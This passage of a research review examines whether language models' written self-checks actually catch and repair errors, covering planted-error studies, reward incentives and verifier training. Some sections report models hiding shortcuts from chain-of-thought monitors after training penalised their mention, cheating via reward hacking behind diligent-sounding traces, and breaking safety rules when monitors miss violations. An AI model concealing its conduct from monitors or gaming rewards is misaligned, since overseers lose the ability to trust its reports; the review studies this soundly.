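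Three language models graded the items. For each failure, the original model had to explain what went wrong, write itself advice, and try again. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. As in the early tests that used correct answers, only failed items went back for revision, so the score couldn't fall. Because the graders had already identified the failures, this experiment tests whether a model can repair errors that other models have detected. The models repaired about 27% of them.

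Fresh attempts without reflection might have done about as well. If every failed item had the same 23% chance of success on a second try, the total would be 41%. In the version of the task where models had to invent items, valid ones rose from 17% to 28%, slightly below the 31% expected from fresh attempts at the same rate. In the version where they could adapt existing puzzles, valid items rose from 29% to 60%, well above the corresponding 49%. Weatherhead and colleagues also had models replace the failed items without writing any advice, and this did about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection.

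Of the second attempts that failed, 85% failed in the same way as the first, compared with the 75% expected if failures were random with the same overall mix. In one case, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads doubling in number and wrote that it wasn't part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, though it is a standard item. After the graders rejected it, the model submitted the riddle again with the same justification. It had written down the rule against copying but didn't apply it. Models marketed for reasoning improved no more than the others.

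The graders agreed only moderately with human reviewers about which items failed. Even so, the study suggests that detecting an error isn't always the main obstacle to correcting it. On a task with many plausible but invalid answers, a model that detects its mistake may still struggle to find a right answer.

### The same mistake from the model or from a user

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it cannot recognize the error at all, or because it fails to recognize it in its own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tries to separate these possibilities by planting identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continues. One model explained that the answer was 2 when the user's message stated that 1 + 1 is 3, but stopped without correcting the same statement when it was in the model's own reply.

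Tsui measures the difference with a figure called the blind spot:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}.$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when it has to correct its own error instead of a user's. A model that reached the right answer 90% of the time after a user's error and 36% after its own would have a blind spot of 60%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average was 64.5%. The errors ranged from wrong answers on trivial questions to faulty solutions of competition-style problems. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku (52.5%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (41.4%), did somewhat better.

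This is good evidence that models can fail to correct errors they are able to recognize. But planted errors are easier to catch than many of the errors that models make themselves. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as coming from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, perhaps because whatever had caused the mistakes still affected the review.

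Adding "Wait" after a planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without further training. Written doubt can therefore lead to real checking, even when the experimenter supplies it. Part of the effect may be that "Wait" keeps the model writing. Most of the errors had already led to a wrong final answer, so the model could end its reply there, but a reply is unlikely to end on "Wait".

Tsui also compared two small models' activations when an error was in the model's own reply and when the same error was in a user's message. The average difference gave a direction that was similar across different sets of problems, and steering the models along it made them correct more of the errors in their own replies. "Wait" seems to work in a largely separate way, so the distinction between the model's text and the user's is only part of the explanation.

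### Errors in the middle of a solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They had each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, used another model to insert an error, and let the first model continue as if it had written everything itself. In one problem, a worker's overtime pay was 1.2 times her normal rate. When the altered solution used 1.5, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the problem gave a different figure and recalculated.

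Silver and colleagues describe this ability as robust, but most models were much less accurate with a planted error. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with and without one.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, planted error | Math500, no error | Math500, planted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
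| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

Only R1 recovered nearly all of its accuracy. On GSM8K, it solved 87% of the problems when another model had written the opening. QwQ, the other reasoning model, solved 24% under the same condition, though it did well when it continued its own text. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ's training tied its checking to its own writing style.

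The two studies of planted errors have similar numbers for ordinary models. They seem to disagree because one emphasizes that models correct some errors in their own text, and the other that they leave most of them uncorrected. The five models without reasoning training in Silver's table averaged 91.6% on GSM8K normally and 23.4% after a planted error, a relative loss of 74%. Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5%.

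The designs also test different things. Tsui compares a model's response to its own error with its response to a user's, which helps show whether it could have recognized the mistake. Silver and colleagues compare the model's accuracy with and without an error, so a failure could mean that it couldn't recognize the mistake or that it didn't look for one. They place errors early in a solution, when the model has to keep working and may notice a conflict. In most of Tsui's tests, the model has already given a wrong answer and can simply stop. Some of the errors Silver and colleagues use also contradict a number in the question, which makes them easier to catch than a misreading that the model would repeat each time it checked.

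Both studies measure only how models respond to errors, so neither provides a false-alarm rate. To find out whether "Wait" makes checks more sensitive, researchers would also have to add it after correct solutions and count how many the model abandons.

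## Why would a model write checks that do no work?

Training is probably why a model writes checks that don't affect its answer. The model may have learned to imitate checking from its training text. A reward based only on the final answer may not discourage these checks, or developers may have graded the written reasoning and taught the model to write what graders like. A simpler possibility is that checks catch errors often enough to be worth writing every time, in which case most would change nothing even in a model that checks well.

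### Learning the form without the content

People who work through problems on paper write "let me check that", usually after a result and just before approving it. A model could learn where such passages go and how they end without learning to do the checking. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the content of a training trace matters, using a task in which a program can verify every line.

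The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces come from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it has reached and repeatedly picks the cell with the lowest sum of two distances: the distance traveled so far and the estimated distance to the goal. Each time it adds a cell to the list or finishes with a cell, it prints a line with the cell's position and the two distances. A program can therefore check whether a trace is a valid search of a particular maze. For example, it rejects a trace that enters a wall.

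Valmeekam and colleagues trained small models from scratch on 50,000 mazes. They trained one model on only the mazes and their solutions, and another on the A* search trace for each maze as well. For a third, they shuffled the traces, so each maze came with a different maze's trace, followed by the correct path through the original maze. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes that each model solved.

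| Test mazes | Solutions only | Matching traces | Shuffled traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 35.1 | 50.1 | 51.6 |
| Kruskal | 35.0 | 49.7 | 51.9 |
| Depth-first | 21.8 | 30.8 | 41.7 |
| Drunkard's walk (cave-like) | 0.0 | 2.5 | 26.0 |
| Searchformer-style (cave-like) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

On familiar mazes, matching traces raised the success rate by 15 points and shuffled traces by 16.5, a difference small enough to be chance. On two of the unfamiliar types, the model with shuffled traces did much better. None of its traces was a valid search of the maze it was given. The model with matching traces also wrote invalid traces before correct paths, in about 5% of the familiar mazes it solved and 18% of the depth-first ones.

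A model can benefit from writing a trace unrelated to the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that the trace works like an addition to the prompt that happens to make the right answer more likely, and that it needn't mean anything to a person. This fits Levy and colleagues' argument that a trace can be useful to a model without describing its work.

These models are very different from R1 or Claude. They had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens, and they were not trained on any English. Large models are trained on a great deal of text in which the number after an equals sign follows from the numbers before it. On hard arithmetic, Jia and Mu found that changing a number in the working usually changed the answer, so large models use the content of their traces at least some of the time. The A* traces also contain no self-checks. The maze experiment makes it plausible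 that a model could copy the form of checking and still answer well, but it is not evidence that large models do this.

In the training experiment in *First Try Matters*, models learned to write thousands more tokens after their first answer but corrected hardly any more mistakes, which is what copying the form of checking would produce. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open models learned to cheat at their tasks during reinforcement learning. Some runs included a KL penalty, which penalizes a model for moving its word probabilities away from those of the original model. Models in these runs still learned to cheat, but their traces described a real attempt to solve the problem. One explanation is that keeping the original wording avoided the penalty, while the reward for cheating outweighed the penalty for the cheat itself. If so, a model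 can keep writing diligent-sounding text because the original model wrote that way.

### When only the answer earns a reward

A reward like R1-Zero's, which scored the final answer and the format, doesn't penalize idle checks. This explains why training doesn't remove them, but not why they become common.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a problem and writes an idle check in half of them. Seventy percent of the attempts succeed, with or without the check. The algorithm behind R1 scores each attempt against the average for its group, so a success counts for roughly +0.3 and a failure for −0.7. The 50 attempts with a check include 35 successes and 15 failures:

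$$35 \times 0.3 - 15 \times 0.7 = 0.$$

If writing a check doesn't affect the success rate, the training pushes toward and away from writing it cancel on average. In a real training run they wouldn't cancel exactly, so the habit could drift up or down by chance. For checks to spread steadily, they have to raise the success rate at least a little, or some other part of the training has to favor them.

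There is some direct evidence that rewarding only answers doesn't keep the reasoning text valid. The 2026 version of *Beyond Semantics* adds a round of reinforcement learning with the same algorithm, rewarding only correct paths. The models solved more mazes, both familiar and unfamiliar, but their traces didn't become more valid, and in some cases became less valid as accuracy rose.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that such a reward can favor motivated reasoning, even if nothing grades the reasoning directly. The paper analyzes an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and receives a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule adds 0.3 to the expected reward, the penalty is 1, and the monitor catches one violation in five, the agent gains 0.1 on average by breaking it.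 Training will then favor treating the rule as an obstacle. Baum applies a similar analysis to reasoning. On this account, a check that justifies a violation with a net gain would lead to more reward than an honest check. This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how often real models reason this way. It also applies less well to checking a sum, because approving a wrong answer earns no reward.

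### A first guess that sets off more checking

Even if reward leaves idle checks in place, something else must explain why some traces contain more of them than others. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this variation to a guess the model forms as soon as it reads the question. They made the model answer before any reasoning, 64 times with different wording, then let it reason normally and measured how far the guesses were from its final answer.

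The table splits each task's questions into the half where the guesses were closer to the final answer and the half where they were further away. It shows results for R1 and QwQ-32B on letter counting with Chinese prompts, a set of logic questions called KnowLogic, and AIME 2024.

| Model and task | Right after reasoning | First guess right | Tokens, guess close | Tokens, guess far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
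| R1, letter counting | 99.2% | 55.8% | 557 | 736 |
| QwQ, letter counting | 92.6% | 36.8% | 716 | 866 |
| R1, KnowLogic | 54.0% | 29.4% | 2,966 | 4,214 |
| QwQ, KnowLogic | 51.6% | 29.7% | 5,695 | 7,167 |
| R1, AIME 2024 | 76.7% | 3.3% | 7,935 | 9,764 |
| QwQ, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 0.0% | 10,240 | 13,522 |

Traces were 21% to 42% longer when the guess was further off. In the letter-counting and logic results that Dang and colleagues plot, the model took about as long to reach its first written answer whether the guess was close or far off, and the extra length came afterward. This counts against a possible explanation that harder questions produce both bad guesses and long traces. The AIME comparison is weaker because it covers only 30 problems and measures the numerical distance between guess and answer, which tends to be greater when the answer is a large number.

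Dang and colleagues also deleted the question from the input of a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces, as soon as the model had written an answer in its reasoning, and let it continue. It wrote 31% to 54% less text after that point. Accuracy stayed within about a point on letter counting and rose slightly on KnowLogic and by a single problem on AIME 2024. In another experiment, training wrong first guesses into the model made it check more, and training in right ones made it check less.

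The training experiment is better evidence for their explanation than deleting the question, which could shorten a trace simply because the model no longer has anything to go back to. Deletion also prevents the model from discovering that it misread 17 as 19, so accuracy should have fallen if later checks had been catching many misreadings.

A conflict between a quick guess and a worked answer prompts this kind of checking, so it isn't purely ceremonial. Such a conflict would be a good reason to check again if the quick guess were usually right. In letter counting, however, R1's first guess was wrong 44% of the time and its worked answer less than 1% of the time, so in nearly every conflict the worked answer was already right. Rewarding the final answer wouldn't discourage the extra text, although Dang and colleagues didn't test how the habit arose in training.

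### Penalizing what the model writes

The closest match to Meyer and Rowan's theory comes from a mistake at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

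*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Over the run, solution features that tend to go with shortcuts became 26% more common. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed about level, which is good evidence that the penalty on the text caused the drop in such talk in the first run.

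The 61% is a count of telltale words, and it overstates how many shortcuts disappeared from view. If shortcuts became 26% more common, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46, and the number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most shortcuts in the trace, but it said much less about them.

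Meyer and Rowan expected organizations to make inspection ceremonial when it might expose something damaging. This can only happen if somebody inspects the record, the inspection has consequences, and the record is easier to change than the work. The first two conditions are missing when a model copies old text or is rewarded only for its answers. Google's run met all three, and the record improved even though the conduct got worse. Nobody had to plan this, because training strengthens whatever avoids the penalty, and leaving out a few words is an easy way to avoid it.

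The run differs from ceremonial self-checking because its penalty removed an admission, whereas a ceremonial check adds a reassurance. A closer test would reward a model for writing that it had verified its work, and measure whether its detection rate rose with the number of checks. Cheng also notes that Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's on a test of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, so the same penalty might alter other companies' traces less.

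Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several incidents in which Anthropic made the same mistake as Google. It warns that if developers use traces from the affected models to start off the reasoning of later ones, the later models could partly inherit the distortion. They would then learn by imitation a habit that the earlier models learned from grading.

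Developers can also affect the trace without grading it. In the toy experiments in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, penalizing a model for mentioning a certain kind of cheating in its final output led it to stop mentioning the cheating in its reasoning too, even when it was relevant to the task. This makes the effect of answer-only reward hard to separate from the effect of grading text. If people who rate final answers prefer ones that claim to have been double-checked, training on their ratings might also add such claims to the reasoning, though the experiments didn't test this.

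### Telling the model that someone is reading

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, tried to make answers depend on the written reasoning but report getting only surface compliance. They describe their approach as penalizing unfaithful reasoning, but in the experiment they told a model that someone would monitor its trace and instructed it to mention any considerations about the evaluator or strategy. A program then searched the traces for signs of manipulation and scored them from 0 to 100. The score rose by 5.1 points on average, but much of this increase is just the model following the instruction to discuss those topics.

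To see whether answers depended on the reasoning, they used a model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its activations over the trace with activations from a run without one, and measured how far the log-probability of a reference answer fell. They then did the same with an equal number of tokens outside the trace, as a control. Leaving out some safeguards for tiny values, the score is

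$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{trace}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}}{\Delta_{\text{trace}} + \Delta_{\text{control}}},$$

where each $\Delta$ is a fall in log-probability, and negative scores count as zero. If replacing the trace lowers the log-probability by 3 and the control lowers it by 1, the score is 0.5. A score of zero means that the trace mattered no more than any other part of the input.

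Four of the eight short problems scored zero, and the highest, a logic problem, scored 0.56. These scores average 0.14, which is inconsistent with the text's stated mean of 0.17 and maximum of 0.38. The model also gave every reference answer a probability below one in a hundred thousand, even with the trace. Most importantly, the test compares inputs with and without a trace, not traces written with and without the warning about monitoring, so it can't show that the warning changed the words without changing how much the answer depended on them. Google's accident is much stronger evidence of that kind of split, because what the model wrote and what it did were both tracked in the same run.

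### Do readers reward the form?

Ceremony in Meyer and Rowan's sense needs an audience whose acceptance brings some benefit. A program that marks only the final answer isn't such an audience, but people who rate responses or language models that grade reasoning might be. They would encourage empty checks only if they accepted reasoning for its form when its content was faulty.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this with 800 people in *Critical or Compliant?*. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior was acceptable, and the model's verdict. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had left out a key step, inserted a contradiction, or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed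 with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar judgments.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The first row gives the readers' false-alarm rate and the others their detection rates, so $s - f$ is about 24 points for missing steps and above 50 for the other two faults. These readers' checking was far from ceremonial. Their trust was also about a point lower for reasoning with a contradiction or an invented detail than for sound reasoning.

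Park and colleagues are more pessimistic. They stress that people who agreed with the verdict and trusted the system tended to report fewer errors, and infer that people who agree don't look for errors. That may be true, but the same correlation would appear if people looked for errors first and trusted the system less when they found some.

Missing steps are the most relevant fault here because an empty check announces a step that the model never carries out. Six in ten readers didn't notice missing steps, and agreement barely fell. Vision-language models given the same task also did well on contradictions and invented details but much worse on omissions. Park and colleagues found that omissions were the most frequent fault in the ordinary reasoning of six such models.

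Wording also had an effect. Phrases like "definitely" and "without doubt" lowered the odds that a reader would report an error by about 39%. A reader with a 50% chance of reporting one under neutral wording would have about a 38% chance under confident wording. However, that figure is a single estimate across sound and faulty reasoning. Confident wording may make people less likely to report any error, real or imagined, which would lower both $s$ and $f$. Agreement and trust hardly changed with tone, so confident wording alone did little to make readers more accepting of the system.

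None of these chains contained a self-check, and moral judgments about pictures are harder to verify than sums. Nobody seems to have compared readers' trust in solutions with and without a self-check.

### Can a grader tell a useful check from an idle one?

Developers use models to score far more text than people could read, so these graders matter more for training than human graders do. A model grader could reward only useful checks if it can recognize them. Otherwise, it will reward either anything that looks like a check or no checks at all.

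Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared how important a step looks with how much it matters. They define the importance of a step as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

Here $s$ is the question with the trace so far, $a$ is the next step, $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching a given answer from that point, and $Q(s, a)$ is the chance after that step is added. To estimate these chances, they restarted the model 50 times from each point in the trace and counted how often it ended at the answer it had originally given. They call a step consequential if they are 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

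One trace for a competition geometry problem contains two self-checks that look alike. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and this made no difference to its chance of reaching the correct final answer. In the second, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. That check uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%.

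Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. The best untrained grader did better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the estimates. Training helped mainly with traces that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps that trained graders rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in traces with right ones. Larger trained graders were hardly better than small ones, which suggests that much of the information needed to identify consequential steps isn't in the text.

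These graders had to identify rare events, since fewer than 2% of steps were consequential for the small model that supplied most of the traces. Advantage also misses some useful work, because a step that contains a necessary calculation scores zero if the model would have made that calculation anyway. Still, a grader that can't distinguish the two geometry checks would have to reward both equally, and a model could then earn the reward by writing checks that find nothing.

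Some graders accept even less. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that language models used as graders can accept a reasoning opener that announces a solution without providing one. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Khalifa and colleagues in which unfaithful reasoning misled models that were evaluating agents. So at least some model graders accept the form of reasoning without the substance, and training can reward a model directly for their approval. Whether this has shaped a particular model's checks depends on how its developers trained it, which they seldom describe in enough detail. It can't be the main source of the checks in R1-Zero, because DeepSeek avoided model graders for its reasoning tasks.

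### Checking as cheap insurance

R1-Zero's self-checks have a simpler explanation. A model can't be certain in advance which of its results are wrong, and a check adds only some text. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are wrong, and checking fixes half of those without spoiling any right ones. Checking every answer then raises accuracy by one percentage point, and 99 out of 100 checks leave the answer unchanged. If each check takes 200 tokens, the model writes 20,000 tokens for every answer it fixes. A reward for correct answers counts the fix but ignores the tokens, though someone paying for them might object. The pushes in the earlier example therefore no longer cancel, and training makes checks more common.

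The geometry trace fits this account. Looking for an error means checking some steps that are correct, so the useless check of the setup and the useful check of point A may belong to the same search. Du and colleagues also found that, in correct answers from their small model with its long-reasoning mode off, self-checks and expressions of uncertainty were consequential more often than other kinds of step. *First Try Matters* showed that the text after the first answer removed a good share of the errors on Math500.

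Models only roughly match their checking to the risk of error. R1 changed course more often in traces where its confidence wavered, but a poor first guess also triggers checks of good work.

The insurance explanation also works only if the check would catch at least some errors. It can explain why a sensitive check usually finds nothing, but not why a model writes a check that would have passed any answer, such as Haiku's confirmation of the cosine or OLMo-3-7B's reviews of its arithmetic. A better explanation for cases like these is that the model is copying the form of a check, at least until someone looks at how training produced these checks.

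A small penalty for each token during training could help separate the two explanations. If the model writes checks as a safeguard against errors, they should decline first on problems it nearly always gets right, and last where they still correct wrong answers. If it is only copying the form of checking, they should decline everywhere without any loss of accuracy. Shorter traces alone wouldn't show which explanation is right. When Dang and colleagues tried several existing methods of shortening traces, the average length fell, but a bad first guess still led to more checking.

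## What makes a self-check do real work?

Steering can make a model act on a check it would have ignored, but this doesn't make the check better at finding errors. Models that haven't been trained to check their work often fail to detect their own errors, or to repair the ones they detect. Researchers have tried to improve checking by rewarding good checks, by rewriting traces so that programs can test them, and by having something other than the model do the checking.

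### Rewarding improvement between attempts

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini models answer each problem twice and rewarded them when the second answer was right. Both answers became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow. The models had learned to give their best answer first and leave it unchanged, which earns as much reward on the training problems as finding and fixing mistakes.

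Their method, SCoRe, starts by rewarding right second answers while penalizing any drift in the first ones, so that the model can gain only by revising. It then rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Repairing a wrong answer earns $\alpha$ and spoiling a right one costs $\alpha$. Repeating an answer earns no bonus, whether or not it was right. The table shows the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH problems.

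| | Before SCoRe | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Wrong answers that became right | 10% | 14.5% |
| Right answers that became wrong | 30% | 2% |

Before training, the model's second attempt lowered accuracy by 11.2 points, and after training it raised accuracy by 4.4. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. The trained model changed about 2% of its right answers and at least 14.5% of its wrong ones, so its reviews had become sensitive to errors, although about 85% of wrong answers stayed wrong.

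Some of the reduction in damage may be due to the prompt, which warned that "there might be an error in the solution above". Leading prompts like this can push models to abandon right answers, and Gemini may just have learned to resist them. But on programming problems, where Kumar and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, most of the improvement came from fixing wrong answers. The share of problems that went from wrong to right rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the share that went from right to wrong fell from 4.9% to 3.0%.

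Kumar and colleagues also trained a model on a fixed collection of past mistakes. The model got better at correcting mistakes like those in the collection but worse at correcting new ones it made itself. How a model responds to planted errors may therefore be a poor guide to how it handles its own.

### Rewarding accurate verdicts

Developers can also reward the verdict instead of the revision. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, showed small Qwen models a question with one of their own answers, and rewarded them for judging correctly whether the answer was right. Half the answers in each batch were right and half were wrong. If a correct verdict earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0, the average reward is

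$$\tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-f) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(s-f).$$

A model that approves everything, or flags answers at random, receives a reward of one half. A model can receive more only by raising $s-f$, so this reward gives a ceremonial check no advantage.

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, correctly judged 45.6% of another model's solutions before this training and 62.3% after it. Training it to solve problems instead left its accuracy at about 46%. But for the 7-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of training worked about equally well (69.5% and 68.8%), so the evidence for training on verdicts comes mainly from the smaller models.

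Models trained only on verdicts also solved mathematics problems about as well as models trained to solve them, and the largest used about a quarter as many tokens. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models had stopped writing fake checks and checked mainly when something was wrong. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then let the models continue. The model trained on verdicts reached the right answer significantly more often than the one trained to solve problems, which did only slightly better than the original model.

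Because the two kinds of training produced similar accuracy on ordinary problems, the difference probably reflects better recovery from mistakes. But the success rate combines detecting mistakes with repairing them, and the test doesn't include a false-alarm rate. Chen and colleagues also discarded training questions that the model got wrong at every attempt. These would include any question the model always misreads, so the model got little practice on the errors that self-checks are most likely to miss.

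### Checking the verifier

Proofs are harder to reward because they often have no final number to compare with a known answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. They rewarded it for matching human experts' scores. A verifier could match those scores while inventing faults, so they trained a second model to check whether the faults existed and justified the score. When they added the second model's ratings to the reward, the average quality of the fault reports, as rated by that same model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before.

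Measuring only detection and false alarms would have missed this improvement. The improvement matters for repair, because correctly judging a proof to be wrong doesn't help a model fix it if the fault the model describes isn't there.

The model that wrote the proofs tended to call its own work correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore had it score each of its proofs and rewarded accurate scores. Leaving out the requirement to follow a set format, the reward is

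$$R = 0.76\,g + 0.24\,(1-|g'-g|)\,m,$$

where $g$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $g'$ is the model's own score, and $m$ is the quality of the model's written assessment. Suppose a proof has a fatal flaw, so $g = 0$. The model earns nothing if it calls the proof perfect, but up to 0.24 if it admits the flaw and describes it accurately. A perfect proof that the model recognizes as perfect earns 1.

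In Google's accidental training run, admitting a shortcut reduced the model's reward, and admissions became rarer. In DeepSeekMath-V2, an admission earns reward if it matches the verifier's assessment. But if the verifier misses a flaw and gives full marks, a model that detects the flaw and scores itself 0.5 loses at least 0.12 in reward. The model could therefore learn to overlook the same flaws as the verifier.

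The trained model could revise a proof up to seven times, and average scores rose with the number of revisions allowed. This is weak evidence that the proofs improved, because the verifier assigned the scores and Shao and colleagues had built the proof-writing model from a copy of that verifier. The contest results are more convincing because human experts graded them. With far more computation, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. It checked each candidate proof 64 times. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved passed every check, and on the others it usually identified the real faults. These results cover only 24 problems from three contests, but they suggest that training can improve a model's ability to both find and fix errors.

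Repeating a check helps most when its misses are independent. If each check has a 5% chance of catching a particular error, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is about 4%. But if the model misreads the problem in the same way every time, 64 checks are no better than one.

### Turning steps into claims a program can test

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate a trace into typed steps. A compute step contains an expression that a program can run, an assume step brings in something from the question, a deduce step draws an inference, and a conclude step gives the answer. Each step lists the earlier claims it depends on. A program runs the calculations and checks that no step relies on a claim the trace hasn't yet made. If a program can't test an inference, a language model judges that single step.

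For the cinema problem, the compute steps might be

$$\text{total} = \text{rows} \times \text{seats per row}, \qquad \text{usable} = \text{total} - \text{broken}.$$

A model that doesn't see the trace extracts the values for rows, seats and broken seats from the question. Suppose the trace had misread 17 rows as 19 and written a total of 456. The program would calculate 408 and report a conflict at that step. The extracting model could also misread the question, but it couldn't copy the mistake from the trace.

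On a separate set of solutions to school-level mathematics problems, the verifier detected 90.3% of the faulty solutions and wrongly rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. Its acceptance of a solution therefore reduced the odds that the solution was faulty to about a ninth of what they had been.

When the verifier finds a fault, the model receives a report naming the faulty step and tries again, up to five times. With the same Qwen reasoning model in every role, accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, a gain of two problems out of 30. On a task that required planning a robot's route through a grid, the success rate rose from 60.3% to 89.3% over 300 trials. Telling the model where the fault is should also make repair easier, though the study doesn't measure repair separately.

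The program's checks probably account for only a small part of the planning gain. When Zhong and colleagues replaced them with a language model's judgments, the success rate fell only from about 90% to 87%. Breaking the trace into small steps and giving the model more attempts may have mattered more.

### True equations in a wrong solution

A program that recalculates a result won't merely copy the earlier one, but it may still miss most of a model's errors. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) studied traces from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and fairly weak model that got 27.8% of GSM8K questions right. Algebra software tested every equation in a trace, and a detector combined the results with other signs of error, such as numbers from the question that the trace never used.

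The detector reached an AUROC of 0.741, meaning it had a 74.1% chance of rating a randomly chosen wrong trace as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The main obstacle was that 67.1% of the wrong traces contained no false equation.

In one question, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she sells nine eggs and makes $18. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, but there was no reason to multiply 16 by 3.

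To catch errors like this, Hegde treats the trace as a small program:

$$\text{answer} = \text{price} \times (\text{eggs} \times \text{eaten} - \text{eaten} - \text{baked}).$$

The test changes one number in the question, reruns the program, and asks the model the changed question. When the price was changed to $5, the program gave 5 × 41 = 205, but the model answered 450. The procedure in the trace did not predict the model's answer, so the test rejected the trace. The table shows how often each method rejected three kinds of trace.

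| Kind of trace | Equation-based detector | Changed-question test |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 18.3% | 45.5% |
| Wrong plan, correct arithmetic | 12% | 78% |
| Misread question, correct arithmetic | 28% | 85% |

The equation-based detector flagged wrong plans about 6 points less often than right answers ($s-f \approx -6$). The software tested every equation and still missed these errors, a clear case of means–ends decoupling.

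The changed-question test did much better on these two kinds of error, with an $s-f$ of about 32 points for wrong plans and 39 for misreadings. But it also rejected nearly half of the right answers, partly because the model got only 28.6% of the changed questions right. A pass was more useful, since traces that passed had the right answer 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% for all the traces Hegde could test this way.

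The test also misses errors that a model makes consistently. A model that always read the cinema's 17 rows as 19 would answer 417. If the test changed the number of broken seats from 39 to 49, the program would predict 407 and the model would answer 407, so the wrong trace would pass.

### Finding an error without being able to fix it

Hegde had the model retry the 540 questions that the equation-based detector flagged. The retries corrected 58 of the 473 wrong answers but changed 50 of the 67 right ones to wrong ones. The net gain was eight questions out of 1,319, small enough to be due to chance.

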